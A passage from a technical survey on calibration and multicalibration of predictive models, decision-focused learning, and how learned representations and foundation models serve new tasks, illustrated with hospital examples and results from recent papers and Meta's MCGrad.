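On three of the other four tabular datasets, repairs lowered the worst group's error by at most 0.01 for models that were already well calibrated. On the fourth, a set of mortgage applications, they lowered it by 0.03 to 0.07. For a neural network trained on the mortgage data, the worst group's error was lowest when 40% of the training data went to the repairs, but accuracy was highest when 10% did. Accuracy was about two percentage points lower with 40% than with 10%.

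Repairs helped more with images and text. The 2018 algorithm reduced the worst group's error in five of six experiments. For a vision transformer (a type of large neural network) that detects cancer in tissue images, the error fell from 0.07 to 0.02 with almost no loss of accuracy. But isotonic regression, which doesn't use group information, also helped in four of the six. For a model that detects toxic comments, it cut the error from 0.060 to 0.032, while the 2018 algorithm cut it to 0.043.

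These results are about calibration within groups, not users' losses. They suggest that planners would gain little from specialised rules built from the same groups, but they don't rule out gains from richer rules.

### Why ordinary training does so well

Part of the explanation is that logistic regression is multiaccurate for its own features without any repairs, and the groups in these experiments mostly came from features or pairs of features. Suppose a hospital fits logistic regression by minimising log loss. As the weight on feature x_j increases, the average log loss changes at the rate E[x_j·(p(x) − y)]. At the minimum this rate is zero for every feature, so the errors on the training data are uncorrelated with all of them. If "over 60" is one of the features, the errors among patients over 60 add up to zero.

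More flexible models don't always share this property. In a simulation by Ye and Li with a numerical outcome, a random forest often had a lower squared loss than a linear model but larger average errors in the groups. The linear model's advantage depended on having the group features, and its errors in the groups grew without them.

For large neural networks, *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) gives a different reason. If the best network of some size has errors that correlate, within pools, with a small network, then adding the small network as a correction gives a slightly larger network with lower squared loss. As with the repairs in boosting, the loss can fall this way only a limited number of times, so only a limited number of network sizes can have such errors. At the other sizes, the best network is multicalibrated for small networks. The argument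 assumes that training finds the best network of each size, which no practical method guarantees.

### Noise in the group errors

Some of the remaining group errors in these experiments may also be noise. Hansen and colleagues included groups as small as 0.5% of the data, which in MEPS is about 55 people. Even if a model predicts their risks perfectly, at about 0.17 each, the observed event rate will typically differ from the predicted rate by about 0.05. An error of 0.08 is therefore not unusual in such a group, but in a group of 5,500 people it would be about 16 times the typical noise.

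Guy, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring multi-calibration*, proposed a metric that takes this into account. It sorts the people in each group by their prediction and finds the range of predictions with the largest total error. It then divides that error by the noise expected if all the predictions were right, and reports the result for the worst group. Without this division, the researchers found that the metric became noisy. The metric is also similar to threshold calibration, since errors within a range can cancel.

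### Results from industry

Researchers at Meta, several of whom had also worked on the metric, used it to evaluate a method for repairing models on a very large scale. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) trains a set of small decision trees on the original features plus the model's own prediction, then adds the new prediction as a feature and repeats. Because each tree can split on the prediction as well as the other features, it can find a group whose risk is too high only within a certain range of predictions. The user doesn't have to name any groups. Training stops when the log loss on held-out data stops improving, and if the first round doesn't help, the original model stays unchanged.

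Tax and colleagues tested this on 11 public datasets with between 11,000 and 3.2 million cases, starting each time from logistic regression. The table shows how much each method reduced the worst group's error on average. The first column gives results for many automatically generated groups, and the second for the small sets of groups that Hansen and colleagues had defined.

| Method | Automatic groups | Named groups |
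|---|---|---|
| MCGrad | 56% | 54% |
| Boosting with very small trees, given the named groups | 12% | 51% |
| 2018 repairs, given the named groups | 1% | 36% |
| Isotonic regression | 10% | 16% |

MCGrad's gain was only about 3% on MEPS, the smallest dataset, but 93% on one of the two largest. Its log loss was on average 10.4% lower than that of logistic regression. But this comparison mixes the effect of accounting for groups with the effect of adding hundreds of trees to a simple model, which would improve its predictions anyway. A hospital that trained a tree-based model from the start would already have some of that gain.

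Tax and colleagues say that their findings contradict those of Hansen and colleagues, who found isotonic regression competitive and warned of a trade-off with accuracy. The results are easier to reconcile than this suggests, because the two studies used different metrics and repair methods. In addition, the largest tabular dataset Hansen and colleagues used had about 200,000 cases, and many of their base models were more flexible than logistic regression.

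The production tests at Meta partly answer the objection about weak starting models. On one platform, 27 live models consisted of boosted trees that engineers had already recalibrated with Platt scaling. In online tests, adding MCGrad gave significantly better results for 24 of them, and the new versions replaced the old ones. On a second platform, Tax and colleagues compared models with and without MCGrad in two periods:

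| | First period | Second period |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 120 | 65 |
| Share with lower log loss | 88.7% | 80.3% |
| Median change in log loss | −1.4% | −0.9% |
| Median change in calibration error | −54% | −58% |
| Change in log loss, most improved tenth | −26.5% or better | −16.3% or better |

For a typical model, the repairs halved the calibration error but lowered the log loss by only about 1%. Ordinary training had already come close to the repaired models' log loss, although some models gained far more from the repairs. Log loss is also a weighted average over planners with different cut-offs, so one planner can gain or lose more than the overall change. In the worst tenth of models in the second period, log loss rose by at least 1.75%. Tax and colleagues examined a sample of such cases and traced most to engineers' mistakes, such as using training and test data from different populations.

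Globus-Harris and Livni Navon (2026) showed in *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* that feeding the prediction back as a feature provably succeeds when the trees, or other models the method uses, can make a correction that applies only within a chosen range of predictions. The method then has to round the predictions only once, at the end, instead of at every boosting step. But it still needs enough data to fit these more complex models, and its guarantee doesn't necessarily require fewer records than standard boosting, which needs roughly 1/ε⁴.

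A predictor that is calibrated over all cases can still mislead users who see only some of them. Ragesh and Singh (2026), in *Lost in the Funnel*, studied this problem in Microsoft's advertising system, where a score estimates the probability that an ad is relevant to a search and several filters remove ads before the system makes a decision. If the filters used only the score, it would stay calibrated, because 60% of the remaining ads with a score of 0.6 would still be relevant. Filters that use other information can break calibration. Ragesh and Singh found that calibration was worse at the point of decision than earlier in the process. In a live test in two regions, their correction cut the calibration error at that point by 60–71%, or about five percentage points, and made the ad auctions more efficient. A hospital has a similar problem if doctors refer only some patients to the planner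 and base the referrals on more than the prediction.

### Training for the decision itself

All these methods try to get the probabilities right and leave the decisions to the users. Decision-focused learning instead chooses a model's parameters to minimise the loss from decisions made using its predictions. For the planner, this means minimising the average of ℓ_θ(f_w(x), y) over past patients, where f_w is the model with parameters w. This loss changes only when a patient's prediction crosses the cut-off, so a tiny change in w usually leaves it unchanged. In practice, modellers therefore replace it with a smoother approximation that gradient descent can minimise. Researchers also use decision-focused learning for harder decisions, such as choosing a delivery route from predicted travel times.

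The case for training a separate model for each task is strongest when the model family is too simple to contain p*. In the three-group hospital example, where a model can make only one split, the planner's loss is 0.025 higher with the model trained to predict probabilities than with one trained for the planner. More data would not close this gap, because the probability model uses its only split on a distinction that doesn't matter to the planner.

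If the family does contain p*, fitting probabilities first usually works better, because it uses data from every patient. Suppose the risk rises steadily with a single measurement, patients are spread evenly along it, and the planner needs the point where the risk crosses θ. A model with few parameters, fitted to n patients, estimates this point to within about 1/√n. If the estimate is off by d, the share of patients on the wrong side is proportional to d, and so is the average loss from each wrong decision. The excess loss is therefore proportional to d², or about 1/n.

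Minimising the planner's loss directly uses the data less efficiently. Moving the boundary a distance d from its best position raises the true loss by about d², but only the outcomes of the roughly d·n patients in between affect the comparison. Noise in those outcomes changes the average loss by about √(d/n). The hospital can't reliably detect a difference until d² exceeds √(d/n), which happens when d is about n^(−1/3). The excess loss is then about n^(−2/3). With 10,000 patients, it is about 0.002, compared with 0.0001 for fitting first. Hu, Kallus and Mao proved general results of this kind for decisions with linear costs in *Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization* (2022).

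The same calculation shows how wrong the model family has to be before training for the decision is better. Let b be the excess loss that remains after fitting first, however much data there is. Training for the decision does better once n^(−2/3) is below b, which takes more than about b^(−3/2) patients. Ignoring constants, this is around 250 patients for the gap of 0.025 in the three-group hospital, 1,000 for a gap of 0.01 and 30,000 for a gap of 0.001. This is consistent with what Elmachtoub and colleagues found for families that are only slightly wrong.

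In an experiment by Buja and colleagues on real diabetes data, a tailored model beat ordinary logistic regression at only some cut-offs. A hospital that relied on tailored models would need one for each kind of user.

### Different benchmarks and different limits on size

Results on omniprediction and decision-focused learning can both hold for the same hospital because they assume different limits on the model. An omnipredictor can be much larger than the rules in H that it has to match. In the theory of decision-focused learning, the shared model and the task-trained model normally have to come from the same family. If that family consists of scorecards with ten weights that nurses add up by hand, the shared predictor can't be made more complex, and the planner may do better with a separate scorecard.

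When model size isn't limited, there is much less reason to train specialised models, because a richer family of models can approximate the truth more closely. Large models can also make predictions quickly. On one public dataset with 1.7 million cases, MCGrad ran for 35 rounds of 94 small trees, about 3,300 in total. In a separate timing test, it took about 20 microseconds per prediction. But a hospital with a few hundred records can't fit a model like that reliably, even if its computers could run it.

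A hospital can also use specialised rules to improve the shared predictor. *Multicalibration Yields Better Matchings* (2025) does this for matching problems, such as assigning nurses to patients. A model predicts the value of each possible pair, and an algorithm chooses the set of pairs with the highest predicted total. Biased predictions can lead the algorithm to choose badly, so the paper proposes making the predictions multicalibrated over the cases in which each competing rule would choose a given pair. A competing rule could be a nurse manager's rule of thumb or a model trained for the decision. After training, the hospital needs only the shared predictor and one matching algorithm. But the number of tests grows quickly. With 20 nurses, 20 patients and five competing rules, there are 2,000 combinations of rule and pair to check.

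## Does the same reasoning hold for foundation models and learned representations?

The reasoning carries over only in part, because people use a foundation model for questions that nobody chose in advance. An omnipredictor predicts the answer to one question, such as whether a patient will be readmitted, and its users need no new data because they differ only in how they act on the prediction. A foundation model is a large model that a developer trains on broad data so that others can adapt it to many tasks. They usually keep its representation, the intermediate features that the model computes from x. For each new question, they collect labelled examples (records with known outcomes) and fit a small model, called a head, on those features.

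The two settings look alike because Gollakota and colleagues describe pipelines in which one provider with a lot of data trains a base model and many customers deploy it. But a prediction of one outcome may not be enough to make decisions about another. Suppose two patients both have a readmission risk of 0.3, while their risks of dying within a year are 0.02 and 0.4. Post-processing can turn the 0.3 into a good decision about readmission for any costs, but no function of 0.3 can distinguish the two patients' risks of death.

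Balakrishnan and colleagues blur this difference in their conference abstract on panprediction, which describes a model that can minimise "any loss on any downstream task" after light post-processing. That sounds like a foundation model, although the paper doesn't use the term. But the theorems cover only one yes-or-no outcome, and the "tasks" are groups of patients. In their slides, for example, the outcome is a cardiac event within 24 hours. A cardiac event within ten years would be a different outcome and would need its own predictor.

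A hospital with a list of 1,000 questions could train a panpredictor for each, using the same records for all of them. The number of records it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of questions. But it has to write the list before training, and the records have to contain the outcomes for every question.

### What a representation has to keep

Reusing a representation doesn't reduce performance if a head can compute the best predictor for the new question from it, and that head is simple enough to learn from the available examples.

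Suppose x is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3 or 4, and a representation keeps only whether x is odd. A head using this representation can answer "is x odd?" perfectly. But any head answering "is x at least 3?" will be right only half the time, however many labelled examples it gets, because one of the two odd numbers and one of the two even numbers are at least 3.

*Beyond Task Success* (Meng, Austin and Achim, 2026) turns this into a general condition. Treat two inputs as equivalent if every task in a family has the same answer for both. A representation supports exact answers to every task in the family if and only if it determines which set of equivalent inputs x belongs to. For "is x odd?" alone, the sets are {1, 3} and {2, 4}. Adding "is x at least 3?" splits them into {1}, {2}, {3} and {4}, so the representation must distinguish all four inputs. Adding tasks can only split the sets further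 or leave them unchanged.

This theory assumes that x determines the answer. When the outcome is uncertain, let q(x) be the true risk for the new question. The best head predicts the average of q among patients with the same representation, and its squared loss exceeds that of q by the average variance of q within those groups. If the two patients with death risks of 0.02 and 0.4 are equally common and share a representation, the head predicts 0.21 for both, and the extra squared loss is 0.19², or about 0.036. The planner in the three-group hospital had the same kind of loss because the doctor's model gave groups 2 and 3 the same score.

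The head also matters. Represent each number by two yes-or-no features, "odd" and "at least 3":

| x | Odd | At least 3 | Is x 2 or 3? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | no |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | no |

The two features identify x completely, but the answer to "is x 2 or 3?" is yes exactly when they are equal. No linear head can express that, and the best one gets three of the four numbers right. With the product of the two features as a third feature, a linear head gets all four right. Keeping all the information in x is therefore not enough. A copy of the input, for example, loses no information, but the head has to do all the computation.

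The same features can also mean different things for different inputs. Suppose two features sometimes appear in swapped order and nothing marks when this happens. The pair (1, 0) could then stand for 1 in the normal order or 4 in the swapped order, so no head can determine from it whether x is at least 3. Anyone who knew the order could still recover x. Meng and colleagues prove that a single head can be exactly right if and only if inputs with different answers never have the same features.

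They tested this by applying reversible transformations to the features of a trained model and fitting new heads. The average score on new tasks stayed at 0.41 when every example had the same transformation. It fell to 0.34 with two different transformations, 0.18 with eight, and 0.02 with a different one for each example. Undoing the transformations brought it back to 0.41. A hospital would risk the same failure if it mixed features from two separately trained versions of a model.

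### Equal on the original task, unequal afterwards

A model's performance on its training task doesn't show which distinctions its representation keeps. Meng and colleagues trained some image models only on an original task, and others on the same task plus an extra objective that made a chosen set of distinctions recoverable from the representation. They then froze each representation and fitted new heads, using either 1 to 16 labelled examples per category or all the labels.

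On synthetic images of three-dimensional shapes, all the models solved the original task perfectly on validation data. With few labels, the models with the extra objective scored 0.604 on average on new tasks and the others 0.641. The extra training had slightly hurt. On other tasks, which depended on exactly the distinctions that the objective preserved, it helped a great deal:

| New tasks | Gain from the extra objective, few labels | Gain, all labels |
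|---|---|---|
| Shape images, new rules | −0.037 | −0.003 |
| Tasks that need the preserved distinctions | +0.172 | +0.024 |

The gain of 0.024 is not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −0.026 to 0.099). In both rows, the choice of representation mattered much less once the head had plenty of labels.

Preserving the wrong distinctions can be worse than preserving none. In a related test, ordinary models scored 0.65 on new tasks and models trained with the extra objective scored 0.84. When the researchers shuffled the labels of the distinctions, so that the objective rewarded meaningless ones, the score was about 0.18. These results favour a developer who can guess roughly what later users will ask. The developer doesn't need to know the exact questions, but the model has to preserve the distinctions behind them.

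Large models usually learn from unlabelled data, so nobody chooses the distinctions explicitly. Zhai (2025), in *Contextures*, argues that the training method determines them. Each method pairs the input with a second variable, which Zhai calls the context. The context can be part of the text for a language model, or a caption for an image model. Zhai proves that a representation that captures as much as possible of the association between input and context is optimal for the class of tasks compatible with that context. The association should be neither too strong nor too weak, because a context that exactly copied the input would give no hint about which features matter, and an unrelated one would leave nothing to learn.

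### Why a shared model wins when labels are scarce

With unlimited data, a shared model has no advantage over a specialised one on any single question, as McDermott, Pollet and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Theoretical Framework for Understanding and Building "Any-task inference" Capable Foundation Models*. Their shared model takes a record and a question and returns a distribution over answers. With the question fixed, the model is a function of the record alone. A specialised model could be that same function, so the best specialised model does at least as well when both models have the same limits. McDermott and colleagues conclude that the advantage of foundation models must come from efficiency, learnability or flexibility.

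A specialised model with few labels is far from its own optimum, and this is where the shared model gains. Suppose a hospital predicts a numerical outcome, such as the cost of a stay, with a linear model on 100 features, and the noise in the outcome has variance 1. With n labelled records, estimating 100 weights adds about 100/n to the squared loss. If a representation reduces the record to five features, the head has five weights and adds only about 5/n. Let the representation also discard some useful information, at a cost of 0.02 in squared loss that no number of labels can remove:

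| Labelled records | Excess loss, from scratch | Excess loss, head on the representation |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.200 | 0.030 |
| 1,000 | 0.100 | 0.025 |
| 5,000 | 0.020 | 0.021 |
| 20,000 | 0.005 | 0.020 |

The two methods perform equally well at about 4,750 records. With fewer records, the shared representation does better even though it is imperfect. With more, the specialised model does better because its error keeps shrinking.

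Suppose the hospital learns the five features from 50 earlier outcomes with 1,000 labelled records each. The features are five weighted sums of 100 measurements, so the hospital has to learn about 500 weights from 50,000 records, which adds an error of about 500/50,000 = 0.01. A new outcome with only 100 labelled records then has an excess loss of about 0.01 + 5/100 = 0.06. A model trained from scratch on those 100 records would have 100 weights to learn and would mostly fit noise.

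This works only if the earlier outcomes are varied enough. If all 50 are versions of readmission that depend on the same weighted sum, their records give no information about the other four sums, and a new outcome that needs those sums gains little. Learning theorists call this requirement task diversity, and bounds from around 2020 have the form of the calculation above. The underlying idea of a distribution over tasks is older, and McDermott and colleagues trace it to Jonathan Baxter's work in 2000.

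### How many features to keep

A larger representation discards less information but gives the head more weights to estimate. *Optimal Representation Size* (Njaradi, Dominé and colleagues, 2026) works out this trade-off exactly for a simple model of pretraining. In this model, a hospital runs principal component analysis on unlabelled records to find the directions along which they vary most. It keeps the top m directions and fits a linear regression on them with a separate set of labelled records. The formulas hold in the limit where the numbers of features and records grow in proportion.

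Unlabelled data help only once there are enough of them. Suppose there are 1,000 features, and the records have variance 3 along one special direction and variance 1 along every other. Let γ be the number of features divided by the number of unlabelled records, and λ the variance along the special direction. The squared overlap between the true direction and the estimated one is

(1 − γ/(λ − 1)²) / (1 + γ/(λ − 1))

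as long as γ is below (λ − 1)², and zero otherwise. With 250 unlabelled records, γ is 4 and the overlap is 0, so the top component is no better than a random direction. With 1,000 records the overlap is 0.5, and with 10,000 it is 0.93.

When the new task depends on the special direction, the best size follows from how much data there is of each kind:

- If both unlabelled and labelled records are scarce, the hospital should keep nearly all directions, because it can't tell which ones matter.
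- If unlabelled records are plentiful and labelled ones scarce, it should keep only a few directions.
- If labelled records are plentiful, it should again keep nearly all of them, because the regression can sort them out.

Njaradi and colleagues consider plentiful unlabelled records and scarce labelled ones the most typical case in modern machine learning. In some such cases, adding one unlabelled record lowers the error more than adding one labelled record. Keeping few directions also helps more when the labels are noisy, and less when the new task is poorly aligned with the main directions in the data.

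Njaradi and colleagues checked the pattern on Pythia, a family of open language models with versions saved at different stages of training, by fitting linear heads to classify the sentiment of sentences. With 2,000 labelled sentences, the versions with more pretraining did best with fewer features. With larger labelled sets, accuracy kept rising as features were added. With only about 100 labels, the best number of features was large again. They attribute this to weak alignment between the sentiment task and the main directions in the pretraining data. A practitioner with very few labels therefore can't assume that a small representation is safest.

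### Frozen, fine-tuned and from-scratch models

Particle physics offers a direct comparison of the three ways to build a model for a new task. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Lightweight Foundation Model for Collider Physics with Multi-Domain Adaptation*, trained a network with about 3 million parameters on 20 million unlabelled collisions from the Large Hadron Collider. The network learned to compress a description of each collision into 128 numbers and to reconstruct the description from them. For each new task, the researchers trained a model in one of three ways:

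- Frozen: keep the pretrained network fixed and train only the head.
- Fine-tuned: start from the pretrained network and adjust everything.
- From scratch: train the same architecture from random weights.

They varied the number of labelled collisions from everything available down to 0.1% of it, and repeated each run with ten random seeds.

In two tasks, classifying events into nine types and into 20, both pretrained versions beat the model trained from scratch when labels were scarce. The frozen version was usually best at the smallest sizes. For 20 types of event, its linear head has 20 × 129 = 2,580 weights, while the whole network has about 3.1 million, so the frozen version is far less able to fit noise. With all the labels, the model trained from scratch generally matched or beat the fine-tuned one. The linear calculation predicts this crossing. In three tasks about jets, the sprays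 of particles that a quark or gluon leaves behind, fine-tuning was best overall, and the frozen version stayed competitive when labels were few.

Fine-tuning avoids the fixed error from a frozen representation because it can restore distinctions that the network had discarded. It starts from good pretrained weights and can move away from them as labels accumulate. Wu and colleagues updated the pretrained part a hundred times more slowly than the head, so that a small labelled set would refine the features without overwriting them.

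The researchers also applied the same network to non-collider data. They put gravitational-wave signals and hourly sea levels in the same format as particle tracks, then predicted the type of signal and the number of flood days in the next two weeks. Fine-tuning the network pretrained on collisions gave the best results overall on both tasks, and the same architecture trained from scratch caught up only with more data. However, absolute performance was modest and well below that of methods designed for these fields, so a flood forecaster would still do better with a dedicated model.

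Meng and colleagues found the same pattern in their image experiments, where a better representation added 17 points with up to 16 labels per category and about 2 points with all the labels. Sharing helps most when labels are scarce, so a hospital with many recorded outcomes for one important question has good reason to train, or at least fine-tune, a model for it.

A hospital can also combine the two kinds of reuse. The omniprediction theorems allow x to be any description of a patient, so the hospital can use the representation in place of the full record and let H be a class of heads. It then needs one labelled set for each new question, but not for each user. Each user does nearly as well as with the best head in H for their own loss. A user can still do worse than with the best specialised model trained on the full record, because the representation may discard useful information and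 the heads in H may not be able to express that model.

### Answering a new question without new labels

Some shared models can answer new questions without new labels. McDermott and colleagues call this any-task inference and show two ways to build it. A generative model learns to simulate what happens next, such as a patient's future record given the past one. To answer a question, the user simulates many futures and counts how often the event occurs. A task-conditioned model instead takes the record and a structured description of the question as inputs and outputs the probability directly.

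The generative approach is the closest to omniprediction. If the simulated futures have the right distribution, one model is enough to answer every question whose answer the future record contains, through calculations that use no further data. In McDermott and colleagues' terms, only errors in the model and in the calculation remain. But simulation estimates the risk of rare events poorly. If the true risk is 0.001, 1,000 simulated futures contain one event on average, and more than a third of such sets contain none.

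The test results fit this weakness. *EveryQuery* (2026), a task-conditioned model by Chandak and colleagues, beat a generative model on 85% of 200 prediction tasks built from the hospital dataset MIMIC-IV. Its AUC, the probability that a model ranks a patient with the event above one without it, was 0.17 higher on average, and the advantage was largest for rare events. It also made useful predictions for diagnoses and time horizons absent from its training data. Both models were shared across tasks, so the test doesn't show how either compares with a model trained for a single task.

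An ambiguous question adds an error that training can't remove. McDermott and colleagues give the example of "predict readmission", which could mean within 7 days or within 30. Suppose a patient's risk is 0.1 over 7 days and 0.2 over 30, and users mean each equally often. The best single answer is 0.15, and its squared loss is 0.05² = 0.0025 higher than if the question specified the horizon. The definition of an omnipredictor avoids this problem by fixing the outcome.

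Foundation models for tables fall in between, because they take labelled examples of the new question as input, so the user has to supply outcomes but doesn't train anything. The blog post *Regression should predict full distributions* points out that these models predict a whole distribution for a numerical outcome, from which a user can take the mean, the median or any other quantile. Users with different losses need this kind of output, since the mean alone isn't enough for an actuary with absolute loss.

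### Language models as forecasters

A language model also accepts questions as input, so one model can give probabilities for any event that a user can describe. Users need those probabilities to be calibrated before acting on them, and a language model's training doesn't guarantee this. Language models learn by predicting the next piece of text, called a token, with log loss. Log loss is proper, so the ideal prediction is the true frequency of each token in similar texts. But texts don't report events in proportion to how often they happen. Suppose 60% of the published case reports that match a patient's description end in readmission, while only 15% of such patients are readmitted. A perfect predictor of text would give "readmitted" a probability of 60%, and a planner who took that as the patient's risk would overestimate it by a factor of four.

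Some developers therefore train models to output probabilities directly. McDermott and colleagues mention JEV, which the company TypeSafe AI introduced in September 2026. It takes an input with structured questions and returns a probability for each possible answer. Its training explicitly rewards calibration, but this doesn't ensure calibration on kinds of questions it wasn't trained on.

A forecaster can also look calibrated across all its questions yet be wrong on each one, just as a predictor can be right for a hospital's patients overall but wrong for a subgroup. Treating each question as a group and requiring calibration within it solves this.

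McDermott and colleagues use the same parallel to carry over a known result from research on fairness. If two questions have different event rates and the forecasts are imperfect, the forecasts can't be calibrated for both questions and also have the same distribution among cases with the same outcome. For example, let a forecaster give only 0.2 or 0.8, calibrated on both questions:

| | Question A | Question B |
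|---|---|---|
| Share of cases with forecast 0.8 | 20% | 50% |
| Event rate | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| Share of events with forecast 0.8 | 50% | 80% |

A user who acts on forecasts of 0.8 catches half of the events for question A and 80% for question B. This gap doesn't mean the forecaster treats question A worse. Equalising the shares would require miscalibrated forecasts, but users who apply the cost-threshold rule need calibrated ones.

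### Indistinguishability for generative models

The guarantees behind omniprediction can extend to models that generate more than a yes or no. *Defensive Generation* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives an algorithm that outputs a full distribution over outcomes for each case in turn, then adjusts once the actual outcome is known. The outcomes can be categories, numbers or lists of numbers. The algorithm achieves outcome indistinguishability for a large and possibly infinite class of tests, meaning that on each test, wherever the cases come from, the average gap between real and simulated outcomes shrinks as 1/√T after T cases.

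In one of their examples, the algorithm predicts each token of a text from the features that a frozen language model computes from the preceding text, and outputs a distribution over the next token. The tests are linear functions of the features, with separate weights for each token. If the features and the weights of a test both have length at most 1, the average error on that test is at most 4/√T, which is 0.04 after 10,000 tokens and 0.004 after a million. So the errors are nearly uncorrelated with anything a linear head could compute from the features. This is the multiaccuracy of earlier sections, with test functions built from the language model's features.

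The guarantee applies to this algorithm, which corrects itself as outcomes arrive, and not to the probabilities of an existing language model. It also covers only the properties that the algorithm's tests check. In another example, the algorithm forecasts rainfall in all 50 US states at once, and its forecasts match the real data in their averages and in the correlations between states. But each forecast is a distribution over only 51 possible rainfall patterns. Checking whether the actual rainfall ever matched one of those patterns would immediately reveal the difference, but the tests don't include that check.

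The same method could produce a shared forecaster for many questions. The input would be a question's text, the outcome would be its eventual answer, and the representation would be features from a frozen language model. After 10,000 answered questions, the average error on each linear test would be at most 0.04, whatever the mix of questions. But for a type of question that makes up 1% of the total, this only bounds the average error within that type by 0.04/0.01 = 4, which is too large to be informative. Lowering that bound to 0.1 would take 16 million answered questions, including 160,000 of that type. An algorithm that handled only that type would need 1,600 answered questions to reach the same bound.
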